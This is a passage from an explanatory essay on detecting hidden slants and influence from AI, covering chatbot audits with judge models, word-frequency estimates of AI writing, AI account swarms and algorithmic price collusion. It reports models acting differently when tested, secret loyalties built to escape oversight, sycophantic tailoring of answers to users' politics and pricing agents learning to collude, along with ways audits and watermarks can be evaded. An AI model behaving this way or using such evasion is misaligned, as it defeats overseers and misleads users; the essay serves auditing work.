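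Even the better error rates are a problem when slanted answers are rare. Srivastav and colleagues calculate precision, the share of flagged answers that are really slanted, as follows:

precision = (c × s) / (c × s + f × (1 − s))

Here *c* is the share of slanted answers the judge catches, *f* is the share of innocent answers it wrongly flags, and *s* is the share of all answers that are slanted. Suppose an auditor uses GPT-4.1 as the judge to check 10,000 answers from the rent-control chatbot and tells it exactly what to look for. If 100 of the answers are slanted, the judge catches 88 of them and wrongly flags 990 of the other 9,900. Precision is then about 8%, because only 88 of the 1,078 flagged answers are slanted. If only 10 are slanted, the judge catches about 9 and wrongly flags 999, and precision falls below 1%. With equal numbers of slanted and innocent answers, as in the experiment,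 precision would be about 90%.

If one answer in 100 is slanted, the judge would have to flag fewer than 1% of unslanted answers, instead of 10%, for half of its flags to be correct. A second judge could help by checking the flagged answers. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were entirely independent of the first judge's, the share of flags that were correct would rise from 8% to 44%. But two language models reading the same answer will probably make many of the same mistakes.

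The flags are even less useful when failure is defined more broadly. The company Forum AI asked four major chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. This is a serious criticism of the chatbots, but a test that nearly every answer fails does little to help an auditor find a deliberate slant.

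### Comparing two versions

An auditor can test whether a chatbot is slanted without identifying which answers are slanted. Suppose one version of the chatbot is unslanted, another slants 1% of its answers, and the same judge reads answers from both. The judge flags 10% of unslanted answers and 88% of slanted ones. It therefore flags 10% of the answers from the unslanted version and 10.78% of those from the slanted version.

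With 24,000 answers from each version, the judge would flag about 2,400 from the first and 2,587 from the second. Chance alone would typically make the two counts differ by about 67 (one standard error), and the expected difference of 187 is 2.8 times as large. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses the same threshold, which gives 80% power at a 5% false positive rate. The general formula is:

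answers per version = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The two versions' flag rates are *p₁* and *p₂*, and 7.84 is 2.8 squared.

| Share of answers slanted | Precision when judging single answers | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | about 300 |
| 1% | 8% | about 24,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | about 2.3 million |

More than nine in ten of the judge's flags are still wrong, and the auditor still can't tell which. The comparison works because the judge raises about as many false alarms with one version as with the other, so subtracting one rate from the other cancels them out. Kaplan makes the same argument about judges that are less capable than the models they assess. A judge's biases cancel if they stay the same, unless the judge can't detect any of the change between versions.

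False alarms still add noise, so a judge that catches fewer slanted answers can work better if it also raises fewer false alarms. Without a description of what to look for, o3 catches only 48% of slanted answers, but it flags so few unslanted ones that the auditor would again need about 24,000 answers from each version. Claude Opus 4 catches 98% but also flags 66% of unslanted answers, so the auditor would need about 340,000.

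The calculation assumes that the comparison version is unslanted. If both versions slant 1% of their answers, their flag rates will be the same and the auditor will find nothing. A paired audit therefore detects only a change in slant, so a company that slanted its chatbot from the first release would pass. Testers can get around this if they can run the chatbot without its standing instructions, as the New York Times did with Grok, but any slant that came from training would remain. They also need access to both versions, which outsiders often lack.

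The judge's false positive rate must also be the same for both versions. This assumption is probably the most likely to fail, because new versions often differ in tone and length. If a more confident tone raised the false positive rate from 10% to 10.8%, the result would look just like a 1% slant. Collecting more answers would only make the auditor more certain of the wrong conclusion. Asking both versions about unrelated subjects, such as gardening, would help. If flags rise there too, the cause is probably a change of style.

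Finally, the auditor has to ask about the topics on which the chatbot is slanted. The 1% in the calculation is the share of slanted answers among those the auditor collects, which may be very different from the share in ordinary use. Suppose the chatbot slants only its answers about rent control, but slants all of them, and that 1% of users' questions are about rent control. An auditor who asks the same mix of questions as users needs 24,000 answers from each version. An auditor who asks only about rent control would need fewer than 20, and one who never asks about it would not detect the slant even with a million answers.

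The 24,000 answers must also be independent. Asking both versions the same questions reduces the noise, because some questions produce more false alarms than others. But 24,000 rewordings of 50 questions provide much less information than 24,000 different questions. Kaplan used six wordings of most questions and therefore treated all wordings of a question as a single unit in the statistics.

### Checking the instrument

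Auditors can partly check whether a test is reliable by running it twice on the same version of a model. Kaplan had each of 40 model configurations answer the same questions twice, and measured how often it chose the option that didn't expand its own resources or influence. The two sets of answers differed significantly in 2 of the 40 cases, which is the number expected by chance at a 5% false positive rate. If an auditor finds many more differences than this between two samples from one version, something is wrong with the test.

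Models also vary in how consistent they are. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Claude models gave the same answer 97.5% to 98.8% of the time when researchers repeated identical prompts two to four weeks later. A GPT model gave the same answer only 85.6% of the time after a few days. If 14% of answers changed after an update, that would be striking for the Claude models but ordinary for the GPT model. The researchers also saw a model's behaviour drift while its recorded name stayed the same, so an auditor can't assume that answers collected in March and June under one name come from one version.

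When a comparison finds no difference, the auditor should report how large a difference the comparison could have missed. Kaplan does this by giving the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. If the judge flagged exactly 10% of 24,000 answers from each version of the rent-control chatbot, that range would extend about 0.45 percentage points on either side of zero. A slant in about 0.6% of answers would still be compatible with the result.

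### Choosing a neutral baseline

Comparing versions avoids the question of what an unslanted answer would look like, which anyone testing a single version has to answer. A neutral chatbot might give the two sides of the rent-control debate equal space, or divide the space according to the opinions of economists, or of voters. If economists and voters disagree, a chatbot that meets one of these standards will fail another. Srivastav and colleagues avoided this problem because they knew which of their answers contained manipulation. They consider separating covert manipulation from helpful persuasion or appropriate personalisation in publicly used chatbots an open research question, because the boundary depends on the user and the context.

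The result can also depend on the type of question. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 language models a 75-question Swiss voting-advice questionnaire on policy and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament's lower house. The models agreed most with politicians on the left, as earlier research with questionnaires had found. Barmettler then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. Their votes were centrist and inconsistent across languages. Two models voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals and rejected progressive and conservative ones at similar rates, so they seemed averse to change rather than biased towards one side. Neither test is wrong, but a newspaper that used only the questionnaire would have reported a left-wing slant that might not affect advice on an actual vote.

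Refusals also make a slant harder to measure. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems about subjects including abortion. DeepSeek declined to take a position in 76% of its answers on abortion. When it did take one, its average score ranged from about 0.1 to 8.2, depending on the user's politics, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Scoring each refusal as a 5 makes DeepSeek look moderate and hides how extreme its other answers were, but leaving refusals out hides the fact that it usually gave no opinion. Timoneda treats refusal as a separate outcome, which seems the best solution.

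### Slants that only some users see

In most of Timoneda's conversations, the scripted user revealed a randomly assigned political identity over seven messages, then asked the same question as everyone else and pressed twice for a direct answer. Other conversations opened with the question. In those, Claude, DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemma never took a position on whether abortion should be legal, so an auditor who tested them only this way would have had no opinions to score on that question.

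In the conversations with political users, by contrast, Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in only about 3% of its answers to everyone else. GPT gave an opinion to nearly everybody, and its average score ranged from 8.4 with liberal users to 4.8 with strongly conservative ones. Much of this could be sycophancy, without anyone steering the systems towards a side, since all six also tended to agree with the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

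An average can hide a change that affects only some users. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version had stopped adapting its answers on abortion to liberal users but still adapted them to conservative ones. According to Timoneda, a single bias score would have missed the change because the average position stayed flat. The change suits Musk's politics, but as with X's feed, a benefit to one side is weak evidence that anyone planned it.

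Suppose the rent-control chatbot slants 10% of its answers to landlords, who are 1% of its users, and none of its answers to anyone else. Only 0.1% of all answers are slanted, so an auditor who imitates the full mix of users would need about 2.3 million answers from each version to detect the slant. An auditor who poses as a landlord would need only about 300 from each.

The auditor may not know whom to imitate. If the auditor tests 1,000 possible groups at the usual 5% false positive rate, about 50 will raise a false alarm. To keep the chance of even one false alarm near 5%, the auditor would need a much stricter threshold and about 930 answers per group from each version, instead of 300. The test would then take 930,000 answers from each version, and it would work only if landlords were on the list. If a slant depended on a combination of traits, or on something the user had said months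 earlier, that trigger could easily be missing from the list.

A test can also miss a change in a model's behavior if it covers only one of the model's settings. Kaplan trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on different mixtures of sound and subtly harmful medical advice, and tested whether the training had also made them more self-interested. When the model could reason before answering, a copy trained on 75% harmful advice was indistinguishable from one trained only on sound advice. With reasoning switched off, the same copy chose the unselfish option 30 percentage points less often. Kaplan wasn't studying political or commercial slants, but the result is a good reason to test a chatbot in every mode its users can choose.

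A model may also behave differently when a question looks like a test. Kaplan could not rule this out, but found that answers to the questions that looked most like tests had shifted at least as much as answers to the others. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* emphasises that whoever creates a secret loyalty will want it to escape oversight, so audits of answers offer the least reassurance about this kind of slant.

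## What can large collections of articles and posts reveal?

A paired audit requires access to the AI system, but researchers without access can still study the text that people publish with the system's help. Chatbots tend to favour the same few words across many texts, so counting words in a large collection can show that at least a tenth of the texts were written or edited with AI, without showing which ones. Such counts are good evidence of AI use and sometimes evidence of a slant or an effect on people, but they are hardly ever evidence of who wanted the change or whether anyone hid it.

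### Surplus words

During the Covid pandemic, statisticians estimated the death toll by subtracting the number of deaths expected in an ordinary year from the number that occurred. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, did the same with words. They measured the share of biomedical abstracts that contained a given word in 2021 and 2022, extended the trend in a straight line to 2024, and subtracted this projection from the actual 2024 share. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so it had hardly affected the 2021 and 2022 abstracts.

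Here is the arithmetic with invented numbers. Suppose "crucial" appeared in 11% of newspaper editorials about housing in 2021 and in 12% in 2022. The projection for 2024 is 14%, but the word appears in 24%. If nothing else made the word more popular, AI must have touched at least 10% of the editorials. The true share is higher, because some of the editorials that AI touched would have contained "crucial" anyway, and AI doesn't add it every time. The exact relationship is:

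share touched by AI = (observed − projected) / (frequency in AI-touched texts − projected)

Nobody knows what percentage of AI-touched editorials contain the word, but it can't exceed 100%. Using 100% gives 10/86, so AI touched at least 11.6% of the editorials. If only half of the AI-touched editorials contained the word, AI would have touched 10/36 of all the editorials, or about 28%.

Kobak and colleagues applied the method to 15.1 million abstracts. In 2024, "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as they had projected, and the share containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than projected. They then measured the share of abstracts that contained at least one word from a list. This share was 13.6 points above the projection for a list of 291 rarer words and 13.4 points above it for a separate list of ten common words, so they concluded that AI had processed at least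 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts.

New subjects also bring new words, but of a different kind. Almost all the surplus words of the pandemic years named things, such as the antiviral drug remdesivir, whereas almost all those of 2024 were style words, two thirds of them verbs. The surplus of style words in 2024 was also about twice the combined 6.9 points that four words for Covid reached in 2021.

### From a minimum of 13.5% to an estimate of 89%

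*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) extended the method to the full text of 1.19 million papers. The researchers combined marker words into lists so long that nearly every AI-assisted paper should contain at least one of them. The unknown frequency in the formula is then close to 100%, so the minimum becomes an approximate estimate of the share of AI-assisted papers. That estimate was 52% for 2024, 77% for 2025 and 89% for December 2025. In simulations with a known share, the method came within two percentage points of it.

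The 89% includes every paper with signs of AI anywhere in its main text, even if the authors only had a chatbot polish one section. For random 255-word passages from the same month, the estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections. These figures don't show whether AI affected a paper's conclusions.

Long word lists also make the result sensitive to the projection of how many papers would contain a listed word without AI. To compare countries, Holzwarth and colleagues used a somewhat shorter list, and 95% of all papers from 2025 contained at least one word on it. They estimated that 68% of that year's papers were written with AI help, which implies that about 84% would have contained a listed word without AI. If changing tastes among human writers had raised that 84% to 88%, the estimate of AI use would fall to 58%. Surveys partly support the 68% estimate. The publisher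 Wiley found in mid-2025 that over 70% of respondents used AI for help with writing.

The countries ranged from 28% in Britain to 85% in South Korea. British authors may use AI less, or they may be better at spotting and deleting the words it overuses, a possibility Kobak and colleagues raise about native speakers in general. Word counts can't show which explanation is right.

The method can be checked by applying it to years before ChatGPT, when the surplus should be zero. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, did this with Korean abstracts and got false surpluses of at most 2.9 points for lists of words. The surplus-based minimum for 2026 was far higher, at 33%. But when Lee kept only the words that three language models all classed as matters of style, 14.7 points remained, so new research topics may account for part of the rest. Holzwarth and colleagues'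 estimator gives 72% for the same abstracts. AI is clearly widespread in research writing, but the gap between the 33% minimum and the 72% estimate is a good reason not to take any single percentage too literally.

### Markers wear out

In March and April 2024, several papers reported that ChatGPT uses words such as "delve", "intricate" and "realm" unusually often. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that these words began to decline in April in the abstracts of new preprints (papers posted online before peer review). "Significant", which had attracted less attention as a sign of ChatGPT use, kept becoming more common. Geng and Trotta argue that the decline started too early for the new version of ChatGPT released in May to be the main cause. They think that authors had learned which words would suggest they had used ChatGPT.

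"Underscore" lasted longer. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, found it in the full text of about 3% of biomedical papers in 2022 and nearly 30% in 2025. Someone who wants to hide AI use can avoid this word too, or ask the chatbot to avoid it. When Geng and Trotta told a model not to use four known markers, it used them much less but didn't stop entirely. They recommend counting very common words instead, including ones that AI makes rarer, such as "is" and "are", which few authors would think to put back.

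Vocabulary can also change a lot while most other features of writing stay the same. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 2.5 million papers from five disciplines. Of the 14,484 words they tested, about a thousand showed a change in their usage trend after 2022. Use of "delve" peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. The range of topics and the structure of papers mostly followed the trends of earlier years. Such broad averages could miss a slant on one contested question, but they are evidence against the idea that AI help with writing had already transformed what scientists study.

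### AI in the newspapers

Counting words can't identify individual AI-written articles, so researchers use detectors, programs that estimate whether AI wrote a given text. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It classed about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated. The rate was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Weather reports had the highest rate of any topic. At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, opinion pieces were about six times as likely as news articles to be flagged as containing AI text, and many of the flagged pieces came from prominent guests such as politicians and chief executives.

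Pangram's claimed false positive rate on news is 0.001%, which would mean about two false alarms in the whole collection. Bradley Emi and Max Spero, who co-wrote the study, created Pangram, and the figure comes from Emi, so it should be treated with some caution. But the main result doesn't depend on it. Even a false positive rate of 1%, a thousand times worse, would produce about 1,700 false alarms among the 17,059 flagged articles. Most flags would still be correct, because AI use is common in this collection.

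Russell and colleagues also ran a second detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 of the articles. It agreed with 98.4% of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78.4% of its "AI" labels, perhaps because the two programs treat mixed texts differently. If those rates held for the whole collection, GPTZero would have flagged about 8.6% of the articles, almost the same share as Pangram but partly different articles. The overall figure is therefore more trustworthy than an accusation against any one journalist. The researchers also examined ten reporters whose recent work Pangram had flagged several times. Pangram flagged almost none of their work from before ChatGPT, but 40% of their articles from 2025.

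A low average error rate can hide a high one for a particular group. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) describes a test in which seven older detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the English essays by non-native writers but almost none of those by American eighth-graders. This matters for the newspaper audit because Pangram flagged 31% of the articles in other languages, mostly Spanish, and 8% of those in English. Russell and colleagues considered whether machine translation might have caused false alarms, but in a small check, human-written articles still passed after translation.

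The researchers examined 100 flagged articles from different newspapers by hand and found that only five disclosed the use of AI. Readers of the rest had no easy way of knowing that AI was involved. But a publisher saving money on weather reports would look the same in these figures as one planting propaganda. The audit didn't measure whether the articles favoured a side or changed anyone's mind. In the 2026 version of the study, Russell and colleagues add that AI-generated articles were 8.2 times as likely as human-written ones to contain invented claims. Such errors would amount to a slant only if they tended to favour one side, which researchers could check by comparing AI-generated and human-written articles on the same subject in the same newspaper.

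### Comparing places

Many things changed after November 2022, so a rise in certain words after that date could have several causes. Comparing places can rule out causes that act everywhere, as it can when a chatbot update reaches only some states. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, studied 3.8 million answers on 170 question-and-answer sites in one network. Before reading any answers, Liu fixed a list of 56 words that language models overuse. By the second quarter of 2023, use of these words was about 14% above its earlier trend. Liu also drew up 1,000 lists of ordinary words that had been equally common, and the largest rise among them was about 7%.

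Liu expected AI-favoured words to rise most on programming sites, because programming was an obvious use for early chatbots. The words did rise more on those sites, but the link was no longer statistically significant after Liu controlled for site size, answer length and use of mathematics. Of the 15 traits Liu tested, the best predictor of the rise was how often, before ChatGPT, people edited answers within 30 days of posting. The AI-favoured words rose about 29% relative to ordinary words on the least edited third of sites, but didn't rise on the most edited third.

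A general change in English should have affected both groups, so it is a poor explanation for the difference between them. The comparison is weaker evidence about what the sites with a large rise had in common. Liu had no data on who used chatbots, and frequency of editing doesn't directly measure exposure to them. Editors deleting the telltale words can't be the whole explanation, because the difference between sites also appears among answers that nobody edited. People who habitually revise their own answers may have had less use for a chatbot, or chatbots may have been more useful on the least edited sites, many of which are small forums about particular products. Testing 15 traits makes a chance finding more likely, but editing predicted nothing in a comparison of earlier years, and the result usually held up when Liu found it in one random half of the sites and tested it in the other.

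The same design could help detect a political slant. Suppose some housing forums use the rent-control chatbot heavily and similar forums hardly use it. If only the heavy users' posts become more favourable to rent control after the chatbot is updated, news about rents is unlikely to be the reason.

Deciding which arguments to count would be harder than deciding which features of style to count. When Liu let a computer choose the words that had risen most, the resulting lists included "marriage", "oxygen" and "egypt", because the subjects people asked about had changed. Arguments about rent control also become more and less common with the news. Researchers would have to choose the arguments before looking at the posts, and check whether arguments about unrelated subjects had changed in frequency as much.

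### From writing into speech

When a word that AI favours appears in an article, AI may have written it, but in an unscripted conversation the speaker has to come up with it. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 824,634 podcast episodes screened for spontaneous speech. To estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT, they combined the frequencies of other words that ChatGPT doesn't particularly favour and whose use had followed a similar trend before its release.

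In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above this counterfactual between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 63%. In sports podcasts it fell slightly. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. When the researchers repeated the analysis with false, earlier release dates, they found no comparable change. "Delve" later declined in speech too, and by early 2026 it was 15% below the counterfactual in science and technology podcasts. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid it once it had become known as an AI word.

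A smaller study fits this pattern but is less conclusive. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared 22.1 million words of podcast conversation from before and after 2022. AI-favoured words became moderately more common overall, while their synonyms hardly changed. But only five of the 20 AI-favoured words rose significantly, and "crucial" and "realm" fell. The study leaves open whether AI caused the change or these words were already becoming more popular.

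If people pick up AI's vocabulary, some of the surplus words in written text will come from writers who never used a chatbot. This probably affects the estimates only slightly so far. The 44% rise in speech is small beside the 28-fold rise of "delves" in biomedical abstracts, and one would expect speakers on science podcasts to pick up such words first.

An experiment by Yakura and colleagues shows how the habit could spread. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that was secretly instructed to prefer a randomly chosen word from a pair of synonyms, such as "mug" over "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, people described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words. The experiment lasted a single session,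 so it can't show how long the habit would last.

"Delve" may be the best-documented case of an AI system changing how a population behaves without most people noticing. Of the five claims, presence and effect have good support, but direction has none. The model's preference for the word is a kind of slant, though not a political one. Anderson and colleagues cite research suggesting that such preferences arise when developers train models on human ratings of their answers, and OpenAI's later models use the word much less. Vocabulary is easier to change than political opinion, so this case doesn't show that a slanted chatbot could shift votes in the same way.

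### Crowds that may be organised

Deliberate influence may be easier to see in how accounts behave than in the words they use. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes "swarms" of AI-run accounts that keep separate identities and memories, pursue a shared aim and vary their tone. Investigators could often recognise older bot networks because the accounts copied and pasted the same messages. If each account has its own slang and posts at its own hours, someone who reads a single post has no obvious reason to suspect it, just as Reddit users had no obvious reason to suspect the Zurich researchers' comments. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people recognised AI text with only 50% to 52% accuracy, which is roughly chance.

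The accounts may still be detectable as a group. Suppose 30 accounts each post about rent control on one day in ten, independently of one another. About three of them post on a typical day, and no single account's posting looks unusual. The chance that 15 or more post on a given day is about 1 in 28 million, so if that happens, something almost certainly connects them.

The accounts could all be reacting to the news. If the city has just announced a vote on rent control, 30 tenants who have never met might each have a 50% chance of posting that day, which gives a 57% chance that at least 15 of them post. If a coordinated group had a 90% chance of producing the same burst, the burst would be only 1.6 times as probable with coordination as without it. The figure of 1 in 28 million rules out coincidence, but not a shared reaction to news, which was always a more likely innocent explanation.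 It would be more telling if the same accounts also posted at the same time about subjects unrelated to housing, although members of a political party might do that too.

Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms continuously scan live traffic for groups of accounts whose activity is statistically unlikely to be independent, and for accounts whose storylines gradually align. They prefer looking for coordination to looking for falsehood, so that nobody has to decide which opinions are true. They acknowledge that genuine grassroots campaigns also produce bursts of activity, and that operators could train AI swarms to imitate those campaigns. They give no error rates for such a detector, but suggest testing detectors on simulated swarms, where researchers know which accounts are fake. That would measure the false negative rate, at least for swarms like the simulated ones. To measure the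 false positive rate, researchers would also need data from real crowds, such as union members on the day of a strike vote.

Investigators may also start looking after the accounts responsible are gone. In a simulation by He and colleagues, 80 AI agents argued against the majority view among 200 language models playing Reddit users. When the researchers removed the agents after 30 of the 50 rounds, opinion ended up about where it would have been if the agents had stayed. Language models playing people may be much easier to sway than people are, so the size of the effect means little. But real operators can also delete their accounts, leaving investigators with a change in opinion and no accounts to examine.

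Proving that accounts are coordinated doesn't prove that they had an effect. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff ran covert Twitter accounts during the 2016 American election. About 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and the researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

Public posts usually don't reveal who is behind a coordinated campaign, though they sometimes hint at its purpose. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and attract few human visitors. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the articles are mainly meant for the programs that collect training text for language models. This inference is reasonable, but finding out who ordered and paid for the network would take other evidence, such as documents or testimony.

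Goldstein and Lohn describe how AI companies could watermark text by building patterns that they can later recognise into their models' choice of words. A company could give each suspicious customer a different pattern, so that it could trace a post to a particular account. Propagandists could remove a watermark by having another model paraphrase the text, or avoid it by running their own model. Watermarks are therefore most likely to identify people who make little effort to hide.

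## Can hidden influence be inferred from prices and official decisions?

Researchers can sometimes infer from prices or official decisions that software has changed an outcome, but only by comparing similar cases with and without the software. A price provides even less evidence than an article, because it contains no words or arguments to analyse. If software makes every petrol station in a town charge four cents a litre too much, each station's price still looks normal, and drivers may have no unaffected price to compare it with.

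### How programs can learn to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two simple pricing programs compete in a simulated market. Each program could choose from 15 prices, from just below the competitive level to just above what a monopolist would charge. It remembered only the prices both had charged in the previous round. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate.

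The programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each kept a table with 225 rows, one for every pair of prices in the previous round, and 15 columns, one for every price it could charge next. Each cell held an estimate of the total profit that would follow from charging that price in that situation. After every round, the program updated one cell:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

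Here *α* sets how quickly new experience replaces old (0.15 in the main experiment), and *δ* sets how much the next round counts compared with this one (0.95). The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to choosing the price with the highest estimate.

Suppose two petrol stations use pricing programs, and each earns €100 a day at a high price. Keeping prices high is worth €2,000 to each station if each day's earnings count for 5% less than the previous day's. If one station undercuts the other, it earns €130 that day. The other station then lowers its price too, which reduces the estimated value of the first station's earnings from the next day on to €1,900. Undercutting is therefore worth €130 + 0.95 × €1,900, or €1,935. If the first station's program had initially valued undercutting at €2,100, one such experience would lower its estimate to about €2,075, and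 the sixth would bring it below €2,000, so the program would stop undercutting. The other station's program may have lowered its price only because that lost less money than keeping it high, but the effect on the first station is the same as a punishment.

In the simulations, profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on the settings. In the main experiment the figure was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

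High prices alone don't prove collusion, which economists usually define as a scheme that rewards high prices and punishes cuts. Calvano and colleagues tested for such a scheme by forcing one pricing program to cut its price for one round. The other program cut its price in the next round, and in most cases prices returned to their old level after five to seven rounds. More than 95% of the forced cuts were unprofitable. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, so that punishment was impossible, profits fell nearly to the competitive level.

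Other researchers think poor learning is often the better explanation. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) analyses Q-learning programs that settle on high prices because they stop experimenting before they have learned what undercutting would earn. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that in some studies, programs that experiment enough show no collusion, and that collusion can break down when programs move to a market they were not trained in. There is also little evidence that firms use Q-learning. Customers pay the same high price either way, but the cause matters to an investigator because retaliation leaves a pattern in the data, while a program that has never tried a lower price leaves only the high price.

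Another reason for doubt is that the programs learned slowly. At typical settings they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, or 97 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour. But prices started to rise much earlier, and *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) shows that more advanced algorithms can learn to collude much faster, at least in some runs.

### Language models and trading programs

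Language models don't need this much practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pricing agents built on such models compete in simulated markets, and the agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. The paper's August 2026 version reports that seemingly innocuous phrases in the instructions substantially affected how high prices went, and that the agents' concern about price wars was part of the cause. The results also extended to auctions. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes such agents as plausible candidates for real pricing work because they follow ordinary written instructions and can operate in many settings.

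A company's instructions to its AI agent are usually the best evidence of whether it directed the agent to collude. An explicit instruction to collude would be damning, but an instruction to maximise long-run profit would not be, because almost any honest company would write it. To find out whether such wording raises prices, an investigator would have to run the agent in a simulated market and change one phrase at a time. Even then, the test wouldn't show whether the person who wrote a phrase knew it would raise prices.

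Financial markets could have a similar problem. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated trading programs that had private information about an asset. A program that trades heavily on good news pushes up the price, which reveals the news to other traders, so the informed traders earn more as a group if they all hold back. The programs learned to hold back without communicating. In some simulated markets, they did so because aggressive trading triggered retaliation. In noisier markets, an aggressive trade that lost money through bad luck could teach a program to stop trading aggressively, and since all the programs had this flaw, they all became cautious. On a real exchange, each of these small orders would look like ordinary caution.

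### The German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence from a real market. It uses detailed prices from 2016 to 2018 for every petrol station in Germany, where stations have had to report every price change to a public authority since 2013. Trade publications suggested that AI pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but stations didn't announce whether they had bought it.

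The researchers therefore inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The four markers were how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how it reacted to changes in crude oil prices and in the local weather. For each marker, a statistical test found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most. They classed a station as an adopter if these weeks fell within four weeks of each other for at least two markers. About 20% of stations met this standard.

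The 20% figure is not very informative by itself, because every station has some week in which its behaviour changed most, even if it never bought any software. If each station's four weeks of greatest change fell at random over the three years, roughly a quarter of stations would have two within four weeks of each other, or fewer if the researchers also discarded weak changes. The timing is much better evidence. Random changes would be spread over the whole period, but most of the changes found came in the summer of 2017, when the software was arriving.

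The researchers then looked at margins, the difference between the retail price and the wholesale cost. A well-managed station might be both more profitable and more likely to buy software, so they didn't rely on comparing adopters with other stations. They used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a stand-in for a decision at headquarters, which shouldn't depend on the skill of one station's manager. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average.

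Margins increased only at stations with competitors nearby. If the software had merely predicted demand better, it should also have helped stations without local competition. In areas with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all of them had adopted the software than where none had, and there was no increase where only some had.

In a December 2020 draft, Assad and colleagues reported that in areas with two stations, prices rose by about 4 cents a litre, or €2 for a 50-litre tank, where both stations adopted pricing programs. Margins didn't start to rise until about a year after both had adopted, as one would expect if the programs had to learn. Stations also became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

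Nobody has confirmed which stations used the software. If the researchers mislabelled stations at random, they probably underestimated its effect. But the errors may not be random. A brand that encouraged its stations to buy software may have changed its pricing policy at the same time. The new policy would probably have raised margins at stations without competitors too, unless it was about how to treat competitors.

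The study's estimates also changed between drafts. An early working paper by Assad and colleagues estimated the effect at 28% in two-station areas where both stations had adopted. The December 2020 draft raised that estimate to 38%, and the average effect from 9% to about 15%. It also used three markers instead of four to identify adopters, and classified 30% of all stations as adopters. The basic pattern held in every revision, so it deserves more trust than any one of these figures.

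It is harder to tell why margins rose. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows that simple pricing algorithms can raise prices even when every firm is competing as well as it can. For example, if one firm's program instantly matches any price cut, a competitor gains little by cutting its price. The year's delay counts against this explanation, since a simple matching rule should work at once. But managers may have taken a year to trust the software. Alternatively, competing stations may have bought the same program. Harrington (2024) notes that software from one supplier, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany. The researchers couldn't see which program each station used, so Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of pricing software.

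The study is therefore good evidence that the programs were in use and had an effect, but it provides no evidence that anyone wanted them to avoid competing. Clark and Ershov state that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies involved.

### Why parallel prices don't prove an agreement

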